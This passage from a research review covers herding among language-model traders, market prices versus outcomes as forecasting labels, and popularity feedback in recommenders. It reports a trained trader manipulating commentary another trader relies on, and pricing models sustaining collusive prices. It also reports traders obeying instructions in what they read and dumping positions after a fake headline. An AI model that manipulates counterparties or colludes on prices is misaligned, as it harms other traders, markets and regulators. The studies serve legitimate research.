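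Tran and Yu found that training can produce enforcement in language models, but only in a separate game in which two firms set prices. A model trained against a rival that kept undercutting it learned to match price cuts. When the model was paired with a copy of itself, this matching made a 10% cut unprofitable in four of nine training runs. A model trained against a rival that copied its last price learned to keep prices high but did not learn to respond to cuts. When paired with copies of themselves, both kinds of model charged about the same prices and could earn roughly 1.5 times the competitive profit, so a regulator with only the price records could not have told the two kinds apart. The models had at most four billion parameters, and the test covered only deviations lasting one round, so larger models or longer deviations could give different results.

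### Do language-model traders follow one another?

A Federal Reserve staff paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), found less herding among language models than among people. Hansen and Lee used four models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon to repeat an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. In the experiment, eight traders choose whether to buy, sell or do nothing. The asset is normally worth either 0 or 100, each trader's private signal is right 70% of the time, and the price changes after each trade.

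When everyone knew there was news about the asset, the models followed their private signals in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. When there might have been no news, so that the price moved less, the models followed their signals in 97% of decisions and the professionals in 51%. The models ignored their signals altogether in 0–9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When the models did this, they went against the crowd.

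But the models avoided herding partly by making a mistake. In the version with uncertain news, following earlier trades would have been the better choice in more than a third of decisions, and the models never did it. The written reasoning from one session shows why. After a series of sales had lowered the price to 15.52, a model considering an unfavourable signal calculated from that signal alone that the asset was worth 30, and decided to buy. It gave no weight to what the earlier sellers might have known. When Hansen and Lee told the models each time herding was optimal, they herded in 47% of decisions in that version, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A fund that trained a model on profit would probably also push it towards herding.

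The wording also affected the results. When a red signal meant good news and a green one bad news, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got all of its decisions wrong, so a quarter of the total were plain errors. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as before the change.

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues at Caltech, 2025) compared 19 markets of people with markets of 20 copies of the same model, using six models in turn. Each round, a share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, and cash earned 5% interest. After 30 rounds, the experimenters redeemed each share for 14. The average dividend of 0.7 was 5% of 14, so a share was worth 14 throughout. Prices typically differed from this value by 0.7 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.9 with GPT-4o and 5.1 with GPT-3.5, while the average price in the human markets differed from it by about 21.

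However, Grok-2 and Mistral Large produced bubbles followed by crashes, Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below 14 before recovering, and one of three markets that mixed all six models had a bubble. The models' strategies varied less than people's, but this doesn't show herding, because each copy could calculate the value of 14 from its instructions. For the same reason, the experiment shows little about markets where nobody can calculate the right price.

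*AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey by Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), includes two other simulations with contrary results. TwinMarket connected language-model traders through a simulated social network and produced self-fulfilling bubbles. In Lopez-Lira's simulated stock market, traders with similar prompts behaved in correlated ways.

Language models also copy human experts. Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, collected 8,868 analyst reports on companies, each opening with a bullish, neutral or bearish rating, and asked language models for their own ratings. GPT-5 agreed with the analyst 87% of the time when Hu and Zhao removed the rating and 95% when they left it in. When they replaced the ratings with false ones, agreement with the false rating ranged from 11% to 60% across models and was 34% for GPT-5. Since GPT-5 disagreed with the analysts only 13% of the time without a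 rating, the false one must have changed its answer in at least a fifth of the reports.

Copying the analysts' real ratings barely reduced GPT-5's accuracy, but only because its own judgement was about as poor as theirs. Judged by later share returns, the analysts were right 33% of the time. GPT-5 was right 33% of the time with their ratings and 34% without them, while always answering "neutral" would have been right 40% of the time.

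A smaller test found little herding. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) simulated traders who were told how many others were using each trading style. Of the four models tested, only Qwen switched to the majority style on weaker evidence when its instructions described a trader inclined to herd. The p-value was 0.04, but with four models, at least one result that strong would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

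### Why the results conflict

Much of the conflict probably comes from what the prompts contained. Language models seem to rely heavily on whatever number or verdict is clearest in their prompt. Hansen and Lee's traders each had a private signal with a stated accuracy, so they used it and ignored the crowd. The Caltech instructions contained everything needed to calculate the share's value. Hu and Zhao's models were given a report that opened with an expert's verdict and continued with the same expert's analysis. Similarly, in Tran and Yu's pricing game, most of the trained models they tested copied a reference price from the prompt.

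Shared models are another source of similarity, and they can make traders act alike even if no trader sees another's decisions. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, split each trader's action into a response to the gap between price and value and a remainder. If the remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average across N traders is

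(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The part of the variance that is independent across traders shrinks as more traders join, but the shared part doesn't. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and estimated a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and 0.010 for the shared part. If the models' remainders had been independent, averaging over a hundred of them would have reduced the variance to 0.0002. More capable models had more similar remainders, while coming from the same company made no significant difference, so a market of rival companies' best models might be less varied than it looks.

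The link with capability is weaker evidence than its p-value of about 0.001 suggests, because the 21 pairs came from only seven models. The remainder also includes sensible responses to price trends and analysts' views, so some of the similarity may reflect good judgement.

Similarity among AI traders can help or harm a market. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which the asset's value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The price stayed closer to the value as the share of language models among the traders rose, and the average error was 1.3 to 2.1 when all the traders were language models. Then they gave every trader commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. In markets with only language models, the error rose to between five and seven times the error in markets with only random traders. The commentary also included an instruction to use the lower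 estimate, so the experiment partly measures how readily the models follow instructions in what they read, though following such instructions is still a weakness in a trader that reads the news.

Shared reactions are more dangerous when they happen quickly. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), all three recent models tested sold their entire position after one fake headline. In a simulated market with 400 agents that behaved this way, the headline caused a crash in every run. Even without a fake headline, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. The agents didn't need to copy each other, because they all reacted to the same headline or falling price. Automatic halts and strict loss limits outside the model prevented both effects.

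These experiments with prompted traders don't show how a learner trained on profit would behave. A prompted model that loses money by copying an analyst will copy the next one just as readily, unless the loss appears in its prompt and leads it to copy less. Training on profit would discourage copying that loses money and encourage copying that makes money, including during a bubble. Hu and Zhao reduced copying by training open models to prefer answers that disregarded the analyst's opinion and fitted the actual returns, but this training rewarded accuracy about returns rather than trading profit.

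*Stock price formation* (Lussange, Bourgeois-Gironde and colleagues, 2019), an older simulation study, trained each of 500 reinforcement-learning traders on the outcomes of its own forecasts and trades. The traders decided how much to rely on their own estimates of a share's value and how much on past prices. The most successful tenth relied more on value and differed more from one another than the least successful tenth, who relied more on past prices. But each trader had its own imperfect estimate of the value and held positions for up to six months. Language models that read the same news and are rewarded the next day would have neither advantage.

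### A trader that learned to influence another

A learner can also profit by changing what other traders believe. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, built a simulated market from historical orders in nine American securities. A reinforcement-learning trader could influence the market commentary that a second trader used to make its decisions. Byrd rewarded the learner only for increasing its portfolio's value and never told it to mislead anyone.

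The first trader learned to influence the second in ways that benefited its own trades. Its average profit was 50% higher than in a version where it could not influence the commentary, and the second trader's losses were 14% larger. In the terms of performative prediction, the first trader was steering. Its reward counted profit from a better forecast the same as profit from someone else's mistake.

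The 50% figure is rough. It represents about $270 a day, while the learner's results in most securities varied by well over $1,000 from one trial to the next. In two of the nine securities, its profit fell. Byrd measured the profits on the same trading hours the learner had practised on. The second trader also followed a fixed rule, so it couldn't learn to distrust the commentary, as a real trader might after losing money.

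### What regulators say and what live trading shows

Financial authorities treat correlated AI trading as a serious possibility. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, raised the concern that widespread use of AI could make firms' models more alike and markets more correlated, as Hansen and Lee report. A December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, raised the concern that behaviour driven by similar models may become more uniform and harder to supervise, according to Ross and colleagues. Wang and Saxena report that the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous AI agents could trigger a market meltdown. They also report that Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission 13 questions about AI trading agents in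 June 2026, including about herding.

The Federal Reserve paper's more reassuring results do not represent the central bank's position. Ren and colleagues note that current American guidance on financial models, issued in April 2026, does not cover generative or agentic AI. Meanwhile, the broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026.

Ren and colleagues found no study that applied standard herding measures to agents trading in live markets. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) describes a cascade among agents trading 12 cryptocurrency tokens with real money. The agents all ran on the same Qwen model but followed strategies that users had written. Yet 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents were both buying and selling the same token, which suggests that different instructions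 can make copies of one model trade against each other. This figure doesn't rule out herding, though, since a period with 99 purchases and one sale would also count.

Researchers need to know which agents could see one another's decisions to separate herding from a shared reaction to news. *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026) covers agents from four model families in live markets and records what each agent saw before it acted. It also includes a natural experiment in who could see whom, so researchers can compare agents that had the same news but saw different agents' decisions.

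## Should forecasting models be trained on market prices or on what happened?

A trader can profit from predicting events or from predicting what other traders will do. Prediction markets let researchers separate the two. On sites like Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents roughly means that traders give the event a 60% chance. A developer training a model on the question "Will the central bank cut rates in June?" can label it with today's price, which reflects what traders believe, or wait until June and label it 1 if the bank cuts rates and 0 if it doesn't.

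### How many outcomes is a price worth?

Suppose an event has a true chance p, a model forecasts q, and the loss is the squared error. With outcomes as labels, the average loss is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term comes from chance in the outcome and doesn't depend on q, so the best forecast is still p. If the label is a market price m, the loss is (q − m)², which is lowest at q = m, even when the market is wrong.

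But a single outcome depends heavily on luck, so it is a noisy estimate of an event's true probability, p. If p is 0.5, the outcome is always off by 0.5, for a squared error of 0.25. A price that is off by 0.05 has a squared error of only 0.0025. The average of N independent outcomes has an expected squared error of 0.25/N, so matching the price's accuracy takes 100 comparable events. If the price is off by only 0.02, it takes 625 events.

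*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recommends price labels where a model will see few similar questions, as with American presidential elections, which come once every four years, and outcome labels where it will see many. This advice assumes that prices of similar questions err in the same direction. If each price missed by 0.05 in a random direction, the errors would average out, just as the randomness in outcomes does, and prices would stay a hundred times more accurate than outcomes no matter how many questions the model saw.

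Traders' shared errors can show up in market prices. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied 6,150 questions on Manifold, a play-money site, in which people asked about their own goals, such as "Will I finish my thesis draft by Friday?" These events happened 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, compared with 0.9 points for questions about outside events. The overpricing was absent when the markets opened but appeared within a day of trading, even when the person who asked never traded. A model trained on these prices could learn to overestimate people's chances of meeting their own goals by a few points. Training on outcomes would avoid this, but the gain would be small. A correction learned from earlier markets improved later forecasts by only 1.5%, because the prices were wrong mainly in failing to separate the people who would succeed from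 those who would fail.

Prices have the advantage of being available immediately. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes them as more frequent proxy labels that may reflect liquidity, herding and participant errors. The time at which a price is collected can make a large difference. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports that Polymarket's price for a Trump victory jumped by 11 points after the Biden–Trump debate of June 2024, but was only 2 points above its starting level four hours later.

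### Small models trained on Polymarket prices

The most direct case for price labels comes from an Oxford thesis. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained small Qwen 2.5 language models on the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading. Each prompt contained the question, its rules and a news summary written by another model. The label was the current price m, and the score for a forecast q was the negative cross-entropy,

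m ln q + (1 − m) ln(1 − q),

where higher is better.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | −1.661 | −0.415 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | −0.975 | −0.305 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | −0.995 | −0.406 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for comparison | −0.62 | not trained |

A forecaster that answers 50% to everything scores ln 0.5, or −0.69, whatever the prices are. All three Qwen models started well below that score, and Claude was only slightly above it. For the smallest model, answering 50% instead of giving confident wrong answers would have produced more than three-quarters of the improvement, though the trained models did improve beyond that.

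The larger problem is that Levy used Polymarket prices to test the models as well as to train them, so a model that reproduced the market's mistakes would score better than one that corrected them. The trained models predicted Polymarket's prices better than Claude, which had not been trained to do so, but the scores don't show whether they predicted events better.

A market price can reflect a lot of information that the model lacks. For example, one forecasting question was whether either side would break the ceasefire between Israel and Iran by 11 July 2025. The news summary included the false conclusion that this had already happened, and a trained model gave a probability of 100%, while the market price was 0.6%.

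Levy chose price labels partly because of a test on school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, the model's reward depended on how close it came to the right answer. In another, Levy treated the answer as a percentage chance and drew the label at random, so a problem whose answer was 70 had a 70% chance of being labelled 100 and was otherwise labelled 0. A third version rewarded only the correct format. After 512 problems, the model trained on right answers got about 75% correct, the model rewarded for format got 67.5%, and the models trained on random labels averaged 65%. At this scale, noisy labels were no better than rewarding format alone. But the noiseless labels were exact answers, whereas a market price can be wrong. A closer imitation of price training would have used wrong labels, such as 64 for a problem whose answer was 70, and checked whether the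 model still answered 70.

Levy also trained models on the outcomes of questions from Manifold and Metaculus, a forecasting site. The models ended up answering 50% to every question, which gives a Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better) of 0.25. Besides the label, these models differed from the price-trained ones in that their questions came from different sites and they looked up old versions of Wikipedia pages instead of receiving news summaries.

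### A flaw in the outcome training

In a note added on 25 October 2026, Levy conceded that the training method had weakened the results of training on outcomes. The method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each answer's advantage (its score minus the group's average) by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which distorts the model's probabilities.

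Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and a model answers 0.85 half the time and 0.95 the other half. If the event happens, 0.95 scores better by 0.02, and if it doesn't, 0.95 scores worse by 0.18. The event is nine times as likely to happen as not, so the two answers score equally well on average. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores makes both differences the same size. Because 0.95 still scores better nine times as often as it scores worse, training then pushes the model towards certainty.

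Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% without the division. Levy's models had the opposite problem and retreated to 50%. The flaw therefore makes the outcome results less reliable but doesn't obviously explain them.

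### Better results from outcomes

Turtel and colleagues used far more data than Levy. They trained on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions, and later added another 100,000 that software had generated from news. Their 14-billion-parameter model began with a Brier score of 0.215 on 1,265 later questions. After training, with seven forecasts combined, it scored 0.190, which was better than OpenAI's much larger o1 (0.202) but worse than Polymarket's prices (0.151). A model can evidently learn from outcomes despite their noise, if it has enough of them.

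More recent work has repeated this pattern with better models. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air to search dated news and forecast the same event on several dates, scoring every forecast against the eventual outcome. Many of their questions have more than two possible answers, so the Brier score is on a different scale, on which spreading the probability evenly scores 0.771. Training improved the model's score from 0.731 to 0.626, about level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.624. The model still trailed the crowd's forecast, but training reduced the gap from 0.73 to 0.40 on a logarithmic score.

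Most of AlphaBet's gain came from judging evidence better. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. The articles it had found improved scores by only 0.011 to 0.016, whichever model read them. Ye and colleagues also trained versions with and without GRPO's division. The division made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the answer the model rated most likely was right, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed.

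*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian et al., 2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on the outcomes of 2,113 Polymarket questions without showing it the market price. On 265 new questions, its Brier score was 0.254 (lower is better), just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. The questions were hard because the study kept only those priced between 10% and 90%, but the market price still scored 0.189 on them. When the models could see the price, they all scored between 0.186 and 0.215, and none reliably beat it. Seeing the price improved scores several times as much as any training effect in the study.

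*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, November 2026) trains a forecaster on neither market prices nor outcomes. Another language model grades the searches, evidence and reasoning in each step of the forecaster's research, without access to the outcome. Chai, Liao and colleagues chose this method because outcomes arrive late and hide bad reasoning. In 150 attempts at 30 live questions, attempts with reasoning errors predicted the outcome about as well as those without. The trained model scored 0.147 on 126 resolved Polymarket questions (lower is better), ahead of every other agent tested but behind the human reference forecast at 0.134. Grades are available sooner than outcomes, but they make the reward depend on another model's beliefs about what good forecasting looks like.

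### Can a model trained on prices beat the market?

Lee and colleagues argue that a model trained only on market prices will struggle to be more accurate than those prices. It can still be more accurate, because training teaches it the average price of questions it treats as similar, so random errors in individual prices can cancel out. But the model also learns any error that correlates with a feature of its input, such as the words "Will I", and traders often have information that the model lacks.

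The ceiling disappears if the reward also includes outcomes. Suppose each label is the average of the price and the outcome, in the earlier example of 100 even-odds events whose prices are all off by 0.05 in the same direction. Averaging halves the price's bias to 0.025, which contributes 0.000625 to the squared error, and the noise from the outcomes contributes the same amount. The total, 0.00125, is half the error from using prices or outcomes alone.

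Lee and colleagues describe several ways to combine market prices and outcomes as training labels. Halawi and colleagues counted a forecast as correct if it was between the market price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the actual outcome. If the price was 60% and the event happened, any forecast from 60% to 75% counted. A developer could instead reward accuracy about outcomes and penalize distance from the price, with a smaller penalty where few people trade. Or the developer could give the model the price as an input and train it on outcomes, so that it learns when to depart from the price.

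They also suggest using a later price. A question asked in December about a rocket launch before June could use February's price as its label. Suppose the chance is 0.5 in December and a test flight in January moves it to 0.8 or 0.2. February's price is then 0.3 away from December's chance, a squared error of 0.09, while the final outcome is 0.5 away, a squared error of 0.25. If February's traders are right on average, 36 comparable events are enough to match the accuracy of a December price that is off by 0.05. But if the traders share a mistake, the model will learn to predict prices that contain it.

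A model that is given the market price may not use it well. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report from the investment firm Bridgewater, compares forecasts on 76 prediction-market questions from a public benchmark, with lower scores being better. The price alone scored 0.096. An earlier language-model forecaster that could see the price scored 0.109, worse than the price itself. The AIA Forecaster, which combines the work of several agents that search for information, scored 0.085 without the price and 0.075 with it.

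That result came from only 76 questions, and it did not hold on a harder set of 1,610 questions drawn from 322 actively traded markets. On the harder set, the market price scored 0.111, better than the 0.126 scored by the AIA Forecaster, which did not see the price. But a blend that gave the price about two-thirds of the weight scored 0.106, better than either alone, so the forecaster's predictions contained information that the price did not reflect.

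A forecaster can make money even when it is less accurate than the market price. If an event has a 60% chance and trades at 50 cents, a model that forecasts 90% is further from the truth than the price, yet buying on its forecast earns 10 cents a share on average. In a simulation by Turtel and colleagues, the trained model made $52 by betting one share on each test question, despite its worse Brier score. Training on the price alone would have penalized the disagreements with the market that earned this money.

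### If everyone copies the price

A forecaster that copies a good price will usually do well, but only because other people have done the research. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that if a price reflected everything anyone could find out, nobody who paid for research could earn more than someone who just read the price. Nobody would then pay for research, so the price would have no information to reflect, and research would become profitable again.

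In their model, a trader can pay a cost c for a signal about what an asset will pay. Let V₁ be the remaining variance of the payoff for someone who knows the signal, and V₂ the remaining variance for someone who knows only the price. When some traders buy the signal and others don't, the two groups must do equally well, which requires

V₂/V₁ = e²ᵃᶜ,

where a measures how much traders dislike risk. If ac is 0.1, the ratio is 1.22, so the price leaves 22% more variance than the signal does. The ratio is above 1 whenever research costs anything, and it falls as research gets cheaper.

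AI could therefore make prices more or less informative. Agents that read court filings for a few cents should make them more informative. Agents that replace human researchers and only copy the price should make them less informative, until the neglected information is valuable enough for somebody to look for it again. Traders in the model would do so, but a learner rewarded for matching the price has no reason to.

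Copying can also prolong an old mistake, because errors fade slowly under strong positive feedback. If models trained on the previous round's prices determine 90% of each new price, a 5-point error is still 1.7 points ten rounds after informed traders discover it. Those traders could speed up the correction by betting more, if they have the money. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) describes a field experiment in which Rasooly and Rozzi randomly shocked prices in 817 prediction markets. The effects were still present after 60 days.

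Galanis tested whether AI agents can combine information that none of them has alone. In each simulated market, three language models received private signals that together revealed the answer to a yes-or-no question, then took turns trading. In theory, rational traders should bring the price close to the truth in every version of the market. The typical market gave the right answer a probability of almost 1 in the two easier versions and 0.73 in a harder one. In the hardest version, which required several steps of reasoning about what the others knew, the probability was 0.5, no better than chance.

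Stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did better in the three easier versions but not in the hardest, where their prices were near 0.5 instead of confidently wrong. Prices near 0.5 do less damage as labels. Galanis gave the agents their signals for free, so the experiment tests whether agents can combine information but not whether they would pay to gather it.

### The most visible market in 2024

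Real prediction markets also vary in how well they combine information. *Prediction Markets?* (Clinton and Huang, 2025) analysed more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the 2024 American presidential campaign. It found that 93% of markets on PredictIt predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. Identical contracts traded at different prices on different exchanges, so the training label for a question would have depended on which exchange the developer took the price from.

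Nechepurenko points out that Polymarket, the least accurate of the three by this measure, was also the largest and most widely cited. But the measure is crude, because a low figure can mean closer questions rather than worse prices. If every contract on a site trades at 67 cents and the prices are perfectly calibrated, the site will be right 67% of the time. Nechepurenko also cites a test by Sethi and colleagues of whether a trader who believed a forecast and bet accordingly would have made money. By that standard, prediction markets did better than statistical models based on polls. The 2024 figures are a good reason for developers not to treat trading volume as proof of accuracy when choosing markets for training, but they don't show that popularity made Polymarket less accurate.

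A widely watched price may also influence the event it forecasts. After the June 2024 debate, Polymarket's odds that Joe Biden would withdraw from the race rose from about 19% to about 50% by the next day. Nechepurenko argues that donors, party officials and journalists were then responding to the odds as well as to the debate. If donors held back money because the odds made withdrawal look likely, the price helped cause it. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, because the same people were also following polls and the news. Separating the price's influence from theirs would require something that moved the price for unrelated reasons.

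If the effect is real, outcome labels also partly reflect traders' beliefs. A model trained on Biden's withdrawal would learn partly from what Polymarket's traders had expected. If people acted on the model's forecasts, a scoring rule that normally rewards honest probabilities might no longer do so.

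## What happens when popularity or engagement is the reward?

A prediction-market question eventually has an answer that doesn't depend on the latest price, but there is no such answer for a song's play count, a comment's score or an advert's click rate. These numbers are themselves the outcome, and the people and algorithms that produce them see the earlier ones.

These counts reflect other users' choices and the platform's predictions as well as people's own tastes. They also reflect creators' guesses, because creators make what they expect the platform to rank highly.

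### Eight histories of one music market

Nobody can rerun the real music market to see whether the same songs would become hits again. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a small market that they could run several times at once. Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people, most of them under 25, visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them free.

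A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest entered one of eight separate worlds, where they also saw how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads. The experiment measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the group that saw no counts, where people chose independently. This measures appeal to this audience, not musical merit.

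In the first experiment, each of the 7,149 participants saw the songs in a random order. In the second, which had 7,192 participants, those in the eight worlds saw the most downloaded songs first. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and the second experiment produced more inequality than the first.

Success also became harder to predict. Each world had about 700 participants and only about 20 downloads per song, so two worlds would have differed somewhat even if everyone had ignored the download counts. To allow for this, Salganik and colleagues repeatedly split the independent group into random halves, each about the size of a world. In both experiments, songs' download shares differed more between worlds than between halves, by a statistically significant margin.

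Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and colleagues suggest that even experts who judge individual tastes well fail to pick hits, because those tastes don't fully determine which songs succeed. A model trained on one world's downloads would have the same difficulty. It would learn the songs' appeal mixed with the effects of chance in that world, and more data from the same world would not separate them. Averaging downloads across the eight worlds would help, but a real platform has data from only one.

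The larger effect in the second experiment may not come from the counts alone. Songs at the top of a list probably attract more clicks even without a number beside them, and the share of women among participants also rose from 36% to 74% when recruitment changed. The combined effect of ranking and counts is the relevant one for a platform that uses both.

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts later inverted the songs' true popularity in a market with 12,207 participants, so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs regained their popularity, and people downloaded less music overall.

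### One random vote

A much smaller push can also have a lasting effect. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) worked with a news site where readers vote comments up or down. Over five months, they gave randomly chosen comments a single false vote. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, 4,049 comments received a false up-vote, 1,942 a false down-vote and 95,290 neither.

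A comment that had received a false up-vote was 32% more likely to get an up-vote from the next reader, and its final score was 25% higher on average. False down-votes attracted more down-votes, but also more up-votes from readers who seemed to be correcting them, and the two effects cancelled out. MIT News reports that false up-votes led to herding on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, IT or general news. Taylor (2013), one of the experimenters, adds in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that there was little evidence that the false votes drew in different kinds of voters, so at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions.

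Because the votes were random, the comments in each group were equally good on average, so the 25% difference can't reflect quality. In a large training set, the effects of random first votes would mostly average out, but real first votes aren't random. If they tend to come from an author's friends, a model trained on final scores could learn to favour well-connected authors.

The asymmetry between up-votes and down-votes did not replicate on Reddit. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) cast random votes there for several months from September 2013. An up-vote raised a post's final score by 11% on average, and a down-vote lowered it by 5%. For comments, an up-vote did not significantly raise the average score, while a down-vote lowered it by 37%.

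One likely reason for the difference is that Reddit orders items by score, so a down-vote also moves a comment to where fewer people will see and correct it, whereas Muchnik's site ordered comments by time. But the result for comments is less reliable than the result for posts. Each comment was supposed to have an equal chance of getting an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote, yet the groups contained 35,704, 31,830 and 28,952 comments. Chance would almost never produce differences this large, so either the assignment or the later data collection was uneven. The groups of posts were about equal in size, with roughly 31,000 in each.

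### How a click becomes a training label

Recommender systems turn this kind of early luck into training data. Suppose a news site has two equally good articles, A and B, and each gets a click from a fifth of the readers who notice it. In a short trial, A happens to get one click and B gets none.

1. **Prediction.** A model trained on the trial predicts a higher click rate for A.
2. **Exposure.** The site puts A first and B second. Every reader notices the first article, but only half notice the second.
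3. **Click.** Out of 1,000 readers, 200 click on A and 100 click on B.
4. **Training label.** The site's records show that it displayed each article 1,000 times, so A's click rate is 20% and B's is 10%. The next model learns that A is twice as appealing, and A stays on top.

The model's predictions are now exactly right, so it is performatively stable in the sense defined earlier. A model that put B first would be equally stable. The loop can also keep A in first place when B is better. If 35% of the readers who noticed B would click on it, B would still get only 175 clicks from second place, against 200 for A. To overtake A, B would need more than twice A's click rate among readers who notice it.

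Position bias is the advantage an item gets from a high place on the page. *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (2024) describes it as the most prominent driver of the feedback loop and gives the usual formula, in which the chance of noticing the item in place k is proportional to k^−β. The example above uses β = 1. A site that knew these chances could divide each article's clicks by the number of readers who noticed it, which gives 200/1,000 for A and 100/500 for B, or 20% each. It could estimate the chances by swapping the order of the articles for some randomly chosen readers.

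Adding randomness doesn't always remove the effect of early luck. Suppose a site has room for one article per reader and picks A or B with probability proportional to its clicks, after crediting each with one click to start. Once A gets the first real click, its expected long-run share is two-thirds, and its share has a three-in-four chance of settling above one half. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. After a few thousand clicks, the shares barely move, so they look like a settled difference in taste.

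Popularity can reflect an item's appeal as well as luck. *Evolution of Popularity Bias* (2022) separates three causes of skewed click data. First, some items appeal to more people, so they would get more clicks even if the site recommended everything equally. Second, many models rank an item with more past clicks above one that the user would like just as much. Third, each model learns from clicks on the previous model's recommendations. *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023) calls an imbalance that exists before any recommendation "natural bias" and treats the reinforcement of that imbalance as the serious problem.

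### What happens after many rounds

In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) simulated a recommender's feedback loop for 20 rounds, starting from a million real film ratings by 6,040 people. In each round, they trained the recommender on the data, let simulated users pick films from its lists and added the picks to the data. With all three algorithms they tried, the average popularity of the recommended films rose and the recommendations covered less of the catalogue.

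The recorded tastes of women, who made up 28% of the users, also moved towards those of the whole population, which mostly reflected men's ratings. Only the records changed, not anyone's actual preferences. Some amplification was almost inevitable because the simulated users chose items by their place in the list, regardless of whether they would like them, and could never look for a film themselves.

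*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulates users with more independence, who either take a recommendation or choose on their own each time. The researchers varied how often users took recommendations, from never to always. They used purchase records from 1,021 Amazon customers and listening records from 366 users of the music site Last.fm, and retrained eight kinds of recommender every month for two simulated years.

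On the Amazon data, heavier use of recommendations generally made demand more concentrated. Barlacchi and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every item sells equally and approaches 1 if one item gets all the sales. Under the algorithm that concentrated demand most, the coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody took recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did. Coffee, the best-selling item in one comparison, received 36% more purchases when users took 80% of their choices from recommendations instead of 20%. On the Last.fm data, concentration changed much less, and an algorithm that recommends items similar to those a user already likes brought new listeners to obscure artists.

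The same feedback loop can have a large or small effect depending on the catalogue and the algorithm. In the simulations, the growth in concentration also slowed over time.

Barlacchi and colleagues also found that each user's consumption became less varied as the months passed, which they attribute to the feedback loop. But this happened at every level of recommender use, including when users never took a recommendation, so the recommender can't be responsible in that case. When the simulated users chose for themselves, 40% of the items they considered were popular overall and another 40% were ones they had often chosen before, which probably explains much of the narrowing.

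### When popularity helps quality rise

Popularity can also be useful evidence, because it combines many people's judgements. Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017), in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, simulated a million choices among items whose quality ranged from 0 to 1. Some choices followed the popularity ranking, and the rest followed quality only loosely, so that simulated people chose an item of quality 0.9 only 1.8 times as often as one of quality 0.5.

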